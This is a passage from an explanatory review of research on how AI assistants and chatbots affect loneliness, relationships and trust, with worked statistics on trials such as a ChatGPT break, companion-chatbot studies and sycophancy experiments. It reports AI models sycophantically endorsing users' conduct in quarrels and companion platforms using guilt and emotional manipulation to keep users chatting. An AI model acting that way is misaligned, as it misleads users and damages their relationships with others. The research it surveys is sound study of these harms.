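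Participants' written answers give some support to displacement. Some described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues when they would normally have asked an assistant. These conversations may matter even when the question is trivial, since earlier studies cited by Zhao and colleagues found that brief exchanges, even with strangers, can improve mood and sense of belonging. But about 42% of the written answers described little or no change in social interaction. If the effect is real, it may occur mainly in a minority who had people nearby to ask.

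Other participants said they were less distracted, or more present in conversation. This suggests another explanation, that any reduction in screen time gives people more company and the requests for help are incidental. If so, two weeks without video clips might have had the same result.

The earlier social media experiments show why questionnaires can't easily settle this. The 2020 Facebook study relied on self-reports and found a sizeable shift towards offline activities. In the 2025 trial, Allcott and colleagues measured phone use directly for some participants. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on apps fell by only about 9 minutes because they moved to other apps. Leaving Instagram did not significantly reduce total app time. People who gave up ChatGPT may also have spent much of the time on other websites, so less screen time could explain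 little of the effect. To find out, researchers would need to log total screen time and ideally add a third group that gave up another online habit that takes a similar amount of time.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For example, suppose the break raises socializing by 0.18 SD and, other things being equal, people who socialize 1 SD more are 0.2 SD less lonely (the 0.2 is invented for illustration). Socializing would then account for 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.036 SD of the fall in loneliness, about a third of the total of 0.10 SD. The analysis of the actual data suggested that changes in socializing and in satisfaction with social life may help explain the fall in loneliness.

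The researchers label this analysis exploratory, and it is much weaker evidence than the main comparison because only the length of the break was assigned by lottery, not how much people socialized during it. People who already felt less lonely may have gone out more, or a good week may have made people both less lonely and more social. The loneliness scale also includes a question about whether there are people to turn to, so someone who has just phoned a sister for a recipe might score lower on that question alone.

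### How far to trust a small effect

Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.30 SD, but the effect they found was 0.10 SD. By the formula used for the village trial, a simple comparison of two groups would need 1,568 people in each to detect an effect that small reliably. They detected it with about 250 per group at the end because they surveyed the same people repeatedly and adjusted for their starting scores, which removes much of the variation between people. Even so, based on the reported p-value, the study had only about a 58% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.10 SD.

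Small effects that barely reach significance tend to be overestimates. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, a study with this precision would find a significant effect in the right direction about one time in five, and those estimates would average about 0.12 SD, more than double the true effect. Loneliness was also one of four primary outcomes, which raises the risk of at least one false positive from 5% to about 19% if the outcomes are unrelated. The result would not meet the stricter 0.5% threshold for new causal claims.

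The main analysis also differed from the preregistered one. The researchers had planned to compare the two groups' loneliness at the end of the break, adjusting for loneliness at the start. Instead, they used a model that included every survey wave and added demographic characteristics. They disclosed the change, and using all the waves is a sensible way to gain precision. They also report that a version of the original analysis, reweighted for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and direction. But even a small loss of precision could raise a p-value of 0.03 above the 5% threshold, so those estimates may not be statistically significant.

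Some people didn't keep to the break, which probably made the effect look smaller. Among people who finished the final survey, 81% of the fourteen-day group kept to it, compared with 92% of the one-day group. The researchers analyzed everyone in the group assigned by lottery, which is the right choice because people who give up after three days may differ from those who don't. If those who didn't keep to the break got no benefit from it, the effect on those who did would be about 0.10 / 0.81 = 0.12 SD.

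Dropout is a bigger problem. The one-day break should have kept the groups equally willing to stay, but 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the fourteen-day group were missing from the final survey. Pay may explain the difference, since the one-day group had much less money at stake. In the 2025 social media trial, the gap in dropout was about two percentage points.

If the people who left both groups were less lonely than those who stayed, the results would overstate the benefit of the break, because more people left the one-day group and this would raise its average loneliness more. By a rough calculation, dropout could produce the whole effect only if the people who left were about 0.86 SD less lonely than those who stayed, which is implausible. But if the people who left were less lonely only in the one-day group, a difference of 0.39 SD would be enough.

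To account for missing answers, the researchers used a statistical model that assumes people who left would have answered like people who stayed and had similar characteristics and earlier answers. As a check, they also reweighted the data to give extra weight to the stayers who most resembled the leavers. Both methods are reasonable, but neither can correct for something the surveys didn't record, such as a busy new social life that left no time for questionnaires.

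All of the social outcomes are self-reported. People who have given up AI for two weeks may pay more attention to their conversations, or feel that they should have benefited from giving it up. Asking them each day how many people they talked to is less prone to these biases than asking whether their social life has improved. Researchers could check some of the extra contact against phone records or the diaries of the people they met.

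The participants were also unusual in being paid online volunteers who were willing to do without AI for $40 a week. Anyone whose job depends on ChatGPT would probably have refused, and so might a person with a disability who uses it to write. The findings may not apply to people who stayed away. People who already suspected that they were using AI too much may have been especially keen to join. OpenAI helped to pay the participants through a research grant, but the researchers had chosen to study ChatGPT before they received the grant, and they say the company had no role in the design or analysis.

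### The people who answered the questions

Every request that moved from ChatGPT to a person took some of that person's time. Zhao and colleagues did not survey the relatives who supplied recipes or the colleagues who joined in brainstorming. If those people enjoyed being asked, the experiment missed part of the benefit because it measured only the participants' gain. If they found the questions tiresome, some of the participants' gain came from burdening others. The diarists in South Korea assumed, without anyone checking, that others would be annoyed.

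The experiment also took assistants away from scattered individuals while nearly everyone around them kept theirs. A colleague who still has an assistant may have more time to help, but may also wonder why anyone is asking. One of the South Korean students said that even his professor told him to use a language model to get paperwork over with. Where that is the norm, a person who gives up AI alone has to go against the group's custom to ask for help.

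If a whole office gave up its assistants, coworkers might go back to asking each other questions, and each would receive questions as well as ask them. The effect on loneliness could then be much larger than 0.10 SD, or smaller if everyone fell behind with their work and had no time for each other. Allcott and colleagues mention the same limitation in their social media trial, where the effects might differ if many users left at once. So nobody can estimate AI assistants' effect on loneliness in a country by multiplying the individual effect by the number of users.

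A two-week break from AI assistants doesn't recreate life before them. People may have lost the habit of asking each other for some kinds of help years ago, along with the knowledge of who is good at what, and two weeks is too short to rebuild either. Trials that introduce people to chatbots have a different limitation, because new users haven't yet formed habits of relying on them.

A better test would assign whole offices or student residences to give up assistants together, as GoBifo's evaluators assigned whole villages, and survey everyone in them. It would be expensive, and the offices that rely most on AI would be the least likely to volunteer.

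## Trials that gave people a chatbot to talk to

Zhao and colleagues took AI assistants away from people who already used them. Other researchers have instead asked people to talk to a chatbot every day for weeks, often to find out whether it relieves loneliness. Their results seem to conflict. Depending on the study, talking to a chatbot works as well as talking to a person, no better than keeping a diary, or worse than doing nothing. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers compared the chatbot with and when they asked people how lonely they were.

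### Nine ways to talk to ChatGPT

In the best-known trial, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it, or about 11 per person per day. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

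The trial combined three ways of communicating with three kinds of conversation, which made nine arms. Participants typed, spoke to a chatbot with a neutral voice, or spoke to one with a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They talked about personal subjects, non-personal subjects or whatever they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence on the AI (needing it for comfort) and problematic use (compulsive use that gets in the way of other things). Only the first two concern a person's ties to other people.

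Random assignment made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes, including loneliness and socializing, although both the people and the chatbot behaved differently between arms. The first version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025), reported some effects of the assigned conditions, so accounts based on it are out of date.

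The trial found no significant effects of voice or subject, but it may have been too small to detect them. With about 109 people in each arm, a simple comparison of two arms could reliably detect only differences of about 0.38 SD or more. Comparing everyone who typed with everyone who used one of the voices lowers that threshold to about 0.22 SD. Adjusting for starting scores would lower it further, but the trial could still miss an effect as small as the 0.10 SD that Zhao and colleagues found.

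The trial also had no group without a chatbot. If all nine versions had made people equally lonelier, or equally less lonely, the groups' results would have looked the same. So the experiment tested whether the style of chatbot matters, but it couldn't show whether using a chatbot at all does.

The most often quoted finding is a correlation. Participants could use ChatGPT as much as they wanted, and in every arm, those who used it more were lonelier, socialized less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. People who trusted the chatbot more or found it more socially attractive also tended to be more dependent on it.

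These people decided for themselves how much to use ChatGPT. Suppose two participants start the trial equally lonely. In the second week, one goes through a breakup and begins talking to ChatGPT for half an hour every night, while the other has a busy month and uses it only as much as the trial requires. By the fourth week the first is lonelier, but would have been even without ChatGPT. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't solve this problem, because the breakup came later. Heavy use may still have made some participants lonelier. To find out, researchers would need to randomize the amount of use, for instance by asking half the participants to talk to ChatGPT for five minutes a day and the other half for thirty.

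### Word games, a diary and a stranger

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to text with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to join a control group that played word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. On days 1, 7, 14 and 21, participants completed a loneliness scale and an 18-question scale of social health, with items such as "I feel I belong in my community". Overall, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

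The word game also took ten minutes and used words on a screen, so any difference between the groups should come from the conversation. But if ten minutes with Replika replaced ten minutes with family, this comparison would miss that harm, because the word game would have replaced the same amount of family time. The trial was also small, with about 90 people per group, so a simple comparison would reliably detect only effects of about 0.41 SD or more.

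Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants how harmful or helpful the daily task had been for their social interactions and close relationships, with 4 as the neutral score. One measure used only the distance from 4, so someone who answered 1 because Replika had harmed their friendships and someone who answered 7 because it had improved them would both score 3. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger impacts, and people who wanted company more tended to see it as more humanlike. Wanting company may therefore lead people to see a chatbot as more humanlike, which may increase its effect on their other relationships. But the researchers did not randomize how humanlike Replika seemed, and the analysis connects several opinions held by the same person.

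For *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), Li, Folk and colleagues at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student chosen at random, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to be as supportive as possible, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and Sam was no more effective than the journal.

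SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by roughly 9% among students paired with a fellow student and 2% among those paired with Sam. For a student who started at 45 on the full UCLA Loneliness Scale, which runs from 20 to 80, those falls would be about four points and one point. Sam relieved negative moods, and the researchers caution that the trial doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier. With about 99 students per group, the trial also can't rule out a modest advantage for Sam over the journal.

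*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) points out that participants had briefly met their human partners in person before they started texting, and that it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. De Freitas led the research most favourable to companion chatbots, but the objection is fair. Someone who texts a person they have met, and might run into again, gains an acquaintance as well as some messages. The trial therefore compared a chatbot with the beginning of a real relationship, which is a reasonable comparison for a university but doesn't show which aspect of having a human partner helps.

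Li suspects that the missing element was the chance to give something back. SmarterArticles reports that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students offered more support to a human partner than to Sam. This fits Li's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the human partners differed from Sam in many other ways.

### Ordinary life as the comparison

In the largest trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, 2026) asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with any AI tool they liked, for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The people assigned to the conversations ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the comparison group, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov reports in Fortune (*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 2026) that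 the trial had 12,365 participants and that those who held the conversations rated them as pleasant.

The researchers' analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), allows for both benefit and harm. Talking to an AI might help people sort out their worries or keep them dwelling on their problems, and it might make them readier to see others or take the place of seeing them. The extra dinners eaten alone are a useful result because they are closer to a relational outcome than a mood rating is.

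The result is in the same direction as that of the two-week break from AI assistants, after which people were less lonely. It is also compatible with Guingrich and Graziano's null result, because the French trial could detect much smaller effects. The researchers designed it to detect effects as small as about 0.06 SD, so a statistically significant effect may be too small for most people to notice.

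It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the AI. The instructions told people to talk about their experiences, feelings, goals and concerns every day for a month. Writing about the same subjects in a diary might have encouraged just as much brooding, but the trial had no diary group for comparison. Participants also kept their own count of the days they followed the instructions. They talked to an AI because researchers had asked them to, so the effect may be different for people who start on their own.

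### One chatbot, three true answers

A chatbot's effect depends on what its users would otherwise do with the time they spend talking to it, so the effect can change even if the chatbot and its users stay the same.

Suppose a university tries out four activities on similar groups of new students. Everyone starts at 45 on the loneliness scale, and students who do nothing new become slightly lonelier as the term goes on. These scores are invented:

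| Activity for two weeks | Loneliness at the end | Effect of the chatbot compared with this activity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 46 | 44 − 46 = −2 (less lonely) |
| One-sentence journal | 44 | 44 − 44 = 0 |
| Chatbot | 44 | |
| Texting a stranger | 41 | 44 − 41 = +3 (lonelier) |

The chatbot was better than nothing, no better than a journal and worse than a stranger. A company advertising the first result and a critic citing the last would both be telling the truth. If the university had tested only the chatbot and compared scores before and after, it would have found a one-point improvement, which matches none of the three effects. Osmonbekov mentions a New York programme in which loneliness reportedly declined among nearly 1,000 older adults who talked to a chatbot. Interpreting that decline would require knowing how loneliness changed among similar people without the chatbot.

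Outside a trial, different people give up different things to talk to a chatbot. Let *p* be the share of users who would otherwise have texted someone, and suppose that the rest would have done nothing new. Using the scores in the table, the average effect is

3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2.

The chatbot reduces average loneliness by one point if 20% of users would otherwise have texted someone, has no effect on the average at 40%, and raises it by one point at 60%. The calculation assumes that each activity works equally well for everyone, which is unlikely, but it shows how the same chatbot could help in a care home with few visitors and do harm in a busy student residence.

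The right comparison depends on the decision. A university choosing between paying for a chatbot and organizing a texting scheme should compare the two directly and count the benefit to both students in each pair, since each is the other's stranger. A psychologist who wants to know whether talking to a chatbot does anything beyond filling time needs a comparison like the word games. Ordinary life is the most relevant comparison for a developer asking whether a product leaves its users better off. People in that comparison group do whatever they would have done anyway, so the developer doesn't have to guess *p*.

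Even then, the average may hide how chatbots affect very isolated people, for whom the answer matters most. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial, suggests in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* that chatbots could be valuable for people more isolated than students are. This is plausible, since very isolated people have less human company to lose. But Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an evidence summary from an app company, describes a study that points the other way. It surveyed 1,200 Chinese college students three times. Students who felt supported by chatbots tended to be less lonely at the next survey, but this link was significant only among those who already had strong support from people. The study was observational, so a trial that recruited isolated people would be a better test of Dunn's suggestion.

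### Relief after a session and loneliness after a year

The strongest evidence in favour of chatbots comes from asking people how they feel just after a conversation. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a companion chatbot for about 15 minutes relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube. They also varied the chatbot's instructions, as Knowledge at Wharton describes. A deliberately useless version had no effect, a helpful but unemotional one had a small effect, and a friendly, empathetic one had the largest. Feeling heard seems to have been the main reason.

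Moen reports that 922 people completed a week-long follow-up, in which those who talked to the chatbot were significantly less lonely than the comparison group on four of the seven days. According to De Freitas's own later review, the benefit did not build up from one session to the next.

The review also says that a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than journaling did. Li and colleagues found no such advantage after two weeks. The two studies had different participants and chatbots, and they also measured loneliness at different times. De Freitas and colleagues asked about it right after a conversation, while Li and colleagues compared scores from before the trial with scores on day 15.

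A person can get relief from every chatbot session and still become lonelier over time. Suppose someone at first rates their loneliness at 6 out of 10 every evening, talks to a chatbot, and then rates it at 5. Suppose also that they gradually stop calling friends, and their rating before each session rises by 0.1 a month. After a year, it is 7.2 before a session and 6.2 afterwards. The chatbot still provides one point of relief each time, but the person is now lonelier after a session than they used to be before one. Researchers who measured only the change during each session would find the same one-point drop all year, and would also find it if the person's friendships had flourished.

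Researchers can't easily keep people in a randomized trial for a year, so the longer studies observe people who choose how much to use a chatbot. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months. This design, called a panel study, lets researchers ask whether a change in chatbot use comes before a change in loneliness or after it.

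When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more emotional isolation on a single-question measure. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Together, the results suggest a loop in which lonely people turn to chatbots and then become lonelier, but the broader measure supports only the first step.

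A panel has an advantage over a single survey. If lonely people had simply used chatbots more all along, that alone wouldn't explain why a rise in use came before a rise in loneliness. But the first rise didn't necessarily cause the second. Someone whose closest friend moves away in March might, because of that loss, talk to a chatbot more in April and feel most isolated in July. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, and Folk told 404 Media that "spiral" was the wrong word, since other changes in people's lives could explain both trends.

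In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured time spent with other people, which neither of the panel's measures counts. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively also spent less time with others in person. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity was 0.17 standard deviations below average in time spent with others in person. Those who spent less time with others also had lower well-being.

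The researchers interpret this as evidence that chatbots displace human company. But although the study lasted a year, this comparison used chatbot use and in-person contact measured at the same follow-up survey. Someone who moved to a new city, knew nobody there and turned to a chatbot as a result would show the same pattern. The analysis adjusted for earlier well-being and chatbot use, but that doesn't settle whether the chatbot use or the lack of company came first. The estimated effect on well-being through reduced in-person contact is also small. Multiplying the 0.17 by the link between contact and well-being, about 0.14, gives a difference of only 0.02 SD. Dropout may also have distorted the results, since 63% of the original users did not complete the second survey.

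The long-term effects may also depend on design features that the trials leave out. De Freitas describes an audit of five companion platforms, which found that all five used emotional manipulation when people tried to end a conversation, for example by making them feel guilty for leaving. De Freitas argues that these tactics exploit the urge to look after someone in distress and could lead people to give a chatbot the care they would have given to other people. If Li is right that lonely people need to feel useful to someone, a chatbot that acted as if it needed them might relieve loneliness better than Sam did and be harder to leave for human company.

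## Flattering advice and the willingness to make up after a quarrel

The chatbot trials measured how lonely people were and how much company they had. An assistant can also affect a single relationship when someone asks it for advice after a quarrel. The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which one in five Americans aged 18 to 29 had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

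Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel usually gives only their own side. Assistants are also prone to sycophancy, agreeing with and validating the user whatever the merits. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agreement makes people less willing to make up. *Science* published the paper in March 2026, after a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

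### Eleven models and human advisers

The researchers first compared 11 language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with human advisers. They took 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or newspaper columnists had already answered, and had each model answer them too. GPT-4o then sorted the replies by whether they endorsed what the person had done or planned to do, rejected it, or took no clear side. The main score was

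endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + rejecting replies).

Humans scored 39%, and the models scored between 77% and 94%. The widely quoted result that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do refers to the average gap in percentage points. In relative terms, the models' average score was more than twice the human score.

The score ignores replies that took no clear side, which made up 69% of the human replies and between 57% and 86% of each model's. Across all replies, the preprint's figures show that the models explicitly endorsed the person's action about 25% of the time and humans 12%. The models differed from humans mainly in how rarely they objected, rejecting the action in only 3% of their replies, compared with 19% for humans.

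A second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the poster was judged at fault in the top comment, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. A model that guessed at random would have scored about 50%, so this result alone isn't enough to distinguish flattery from poor judgement. The models' average endorsement score was 47% on a third set of 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

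Sycophantic replies can be hard to recognize because they often sound measured. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user had pretended to a girlfriend to be unemployed for two years. The model's reply called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

### Imagined conflicts and real ones

In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the Reddit forum. In one, a man spends Christmas at the home of his brother, whose wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. He tells his parents and siblings that his own wife is pregnant, and his sister-in-law finds out and cries for the rest of the day. Reddit users had said he was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read either GPT-4o's reply or a version rewritten to agree with the Reddit users.

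Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought they were in the right. To measure willingness to repair the relationship, the researchers averaged participants' agreement with three statements: that they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves so that it wouldn't happen again.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past. The researchers looked for mild, ambiguous cases, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. Each participant sent eight messages to one of two versions of GPT-4o. Both versions were polite, but the researchers had instructed one to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

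| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who got flattering replies with people who got critical ones. In the live chats, willingness to repair the relationship was 10% lower with the flattering version, or about half a point on the seven-point scale. The reported confidence interval implies an effect of about −0.26 SD, which is sizeable for one short conversation. It means the average person who talked to the flattering version was less willing to repair the relationship than about 60% of those who talked to the critical one.

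Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply significantly changed these effects. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

People nevertheless preferred the flattery. They rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Blatant flattery may be less popular. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested replies ranging from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Trust and perceived competence were higher for neutral or affirming replies than for critical ones, but fell when replies became openly sycophantic.

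### The brother who never sees the reply

The following conflict and both replies are invented. A woman had promised to help her brother move house on Saturday. That morning, tired after a hard week, she cancelled by text. He moved alone, paid £90 to keep the van longer, and hasn't answered her messages since. She asks an assistant whether she did anything wrong.

A flattering reply might read: "You'd had an exhausting week and you were honest about it. Looking after yourself isn't selfish. He'll come round once he's had time to calm down."

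A more candid reply might read: "It makes sense that you needed to rest. But he had already booked the van and had no time to find anyone else, so he probably felt let down. You could apologize for the short notice and offer to pay for the extra hours."

The woman may well prefer the first reply, rate it highly and return to the same assistant after her next quarrel. If she waits for her brother to calm down while he waits for an apology, the rift may last for months. The developer would know only that she was satisfied. Nobody asks her brother, who may never have used the assistant, to rate its advice. If developers train models on users' ratings, they may end up rewarding the reply that is worse for him.

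A longer experiment also found a gap between what users prefer and how their relationships fare. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with an AI discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. People with the sycophantic AI became 0.20 SD less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one, though they spent no less time with others. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, rather than that its advice was the most useful.

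Warning users may not solve the problem. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the live-chat procedure with 2,610 people, all of whom talked to a sycophantic model. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner reduced trust in the chatbot but had no significant effect on how much people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The estimate for repair was +0.06 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.17. Flattery lowered willingness to repair by only about 0.26 SD in the earlier experiment, so the banner could still undo more than half of the harm. The trial also had no group with a non-sycophantic model, so it didn't retest the original effect.

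### Flattery compared with disapproval

Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery makes people less willing to repair a relationship because it keeps their attention on themselves. In the live chats, the flattering version mentioned the other person less often than the critical version did, and it brought up that person's point of view much less often, in fewer than 10% of its replies. This fits the invented example, where only the candid reply explains why the brother might be upset.

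But the researchers didn't vary perspective-taking separately from approval. A better test would add a version of the assistant that takes the user's side while describing how the other person might feel. If people who talked to it were as willing to apologize as people who had been criticized, there would be much stronger evidence that users become less willing to apologize because the assistant leaves out the other person's perspective, not because it approves of them.

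The experiment also doesn't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The flattering version may have made people less willing to apologize, or the critical one may have made them more willing than they would have been on their own. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval, and they had no group that received no advice. As with the trials of companion chatbots, the size and even the direction of the effect could change with a different comparison.

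Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues compared sycophantic with neutral AI in an additional 1,099-person experiment on conflicts. After one conversation, people who had used the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than people who had used the neutral AI. This is evidence against the suggested mechanism, at least for flattery compared with neutrality, but flattery could still affect people's willingness to repair the relationship in another way.

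Ordinary assistants give information along with flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied 1,500 people across 30 decision settings. AI advice was sycophantic, but it still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. The results suggest that people partly discount the flattery and learn something from the rest of the advice. A user who hears only agreement, as in the live chats, has less to learn from.

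Models have also changed since Cheng and colleagues tested theirs between March and August 2025. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 25% of conversations seeking guidance on relationships, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship problems. When tested on relationship conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. This is a demanding test, but it doesn't measure how often the model is sycophantic in ordinary use. Another Claude model graded the responses. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would otherwise have asked.

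### When making up is the wrong advice

Reddit users had agreed that the person was at fault in the imagined disputes, but in the live chats the researchers heard only one side and could not tell who was at fault. The critical version may therefore have told some participants they were wrong when they rightly thought they had nothing to apologize for.

Such advice could be dangerous in an abusive relationship. Someone whose partner threatens them might become more willing to apologize and to change themselves to prevent further threats. That would count as an improvement under Cheng and colleagues' measure. Such cases were unlikely in the experiment because its examples were mild, but they will come up when millions of people use an assistant.

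The risk remains even with a chatbot designed for relationship problems. In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 258 people with a relationship problem to one session with Amanda or a writing exercise about a disagreement. They excluded anyone who reported violence or frequent emotional abuse, yet the chatbot still didn't consistently recognize possible safety concerns. Both groups improved on nearly every measure, mostly by similar amounts. Because the trial had no untreated group, it can't show whether either activity caused the improvement.

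A better measure would show whether advice makes people more willing to repair when they are at fault and less so when they aren't. Suppose three advisers each handle many conflicts of both kinds, with these invented average scores for willingness to repair:

| Adviser | User at fault | User not at fault | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Always criticizes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
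| Judges each case | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

If researchers compare only the average willingness to make up, the adviser that always criticizes looks best, and the one that judges each case looks no better than the flatterer. They can identify the good adviser by how much that willingness differs between the two kinds of conflict. To use this measure with real quarrels, they would need accounts from both people.

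### Asking both partners

Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not what they did. People used the live chats to discuss past conflicts, so some may already have apologized. At the end, the researchers rightly told participants that the chatbot had been set to agree or disagree, but this would have complicated any later check on whether people made up.

A study of both partners could follow what happens after the advice:

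1. Both people describe a current disagreement separately, and independent readers judge who is at fault from the two accounts.
2. A lottery assigns each pair to flattering, neutral or critical advice, or to no advice, and only one partner receives it.
3. Two days and two weeks later, the other partner reports whether an apology came, whether it helped, and how close the two feel. This partner doesn't know what kind of advice the first received.
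4. The researchers screen each person for abuse in private and let either withdraw without giving the other a reason.

The no-advice group could instead do the writing exercise from the Amanda trial, in which people consider the disagreement as a neutral third party who wants the best for everyone. *Love Together, Parent Together (L2P2)*, a plan for a study of parents with young children, also asks people to keep trying to take this view during any disagreements in the next two weeks.

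Such a study would have to be large. If the effect on the other partner were half the 0.26 SD effect on intentions, researchers would need about 930 pairs in each group to detect it reliably. They would also miss many of the worst quarrels, because two people who aren't speaking are unlikely to enrol together.

The 2026 studies that did include both partners were much smaller, and none compared flattering with candid advice. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) randomized 36 pairs among three chatbots that prompted them to confide in each other. With only 12 pairs per group, it could reliably detect only effects of roughly one standard deviation or more. *ASIDE* (2026) had 10 couples revisit an old quarrel by text. An AI guessed each partner's thoughts and feelings, and each corrected the guesses about themselves before both saw the two accounts together. *SpeakSoftly* (2026) tested AI help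 while couples were arguing by text, but only seven couples completed the part with real conflicts. They could switch to their usual messaging app for any quarrel they found too sensitive, so the researchers may not have seen the most serious ones.

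## Trust between strangers when ChatGPT makes the decisions

Much of daily life depends on strangers, such as the seller of a used bicycle or the new neighbour who takes in a parcel. Generalized trust is a person's belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. Researchers measure it by asking people about their trust in others, or by giving them money and seeing whom they trust with it.

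### Who "most people" are

The standard survey question on trust is whether, generally speaking, "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". The US General Social Survey has included it since the 1970s. *Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000) reports that about 40% of Americans had chosen the trusting answer, with 44% of white respondents and 16% of Black respondents doing so.

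These answers are hard to interpret because two people may answer differently if they have different people in mind, mean different things by trust, or are treated differently by others. In experiments with Harvard students, Glaeser and colleagues found that people returned less money to partners of another race or nationality, so people who report low trust may be accurately describing their experience.

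*How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* compared answers to the standard question about trusting "most people" with answers about trusting specific groups in 51 countries. In 41 of them, "most people" mainly meant outsiders, as intended. But the range of people respondents had in mind varied a lot between countries and was much narrower in Confucian ones, so comparing answers within a country over time is safer than comparing them between countries.

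### A trust game with £10

Suppose Ana receives £10 and Ben, a stranger she will never meet, receives nothing. Ana can send Ben any part of her money, and the experimenter triples it. Ben then decides how much to return. If Ana sends £6, Ben receives £18. If he returns £9, the result is

Ana: 10 − 6 + 9 = £13  
Ben: 18 − 9 = £9.

If he returns nothing, Ana has £4 and Ben has £18.

Researchers usually measure trust by the amount Ana sends and trustworthiness by the amount Ben returns. Each pound she sends adds £2 to their combined total, but she gains only if Ben returns more than a third of what he receives. Ben has no selfish reason to return anything, because they play once and anonymously.

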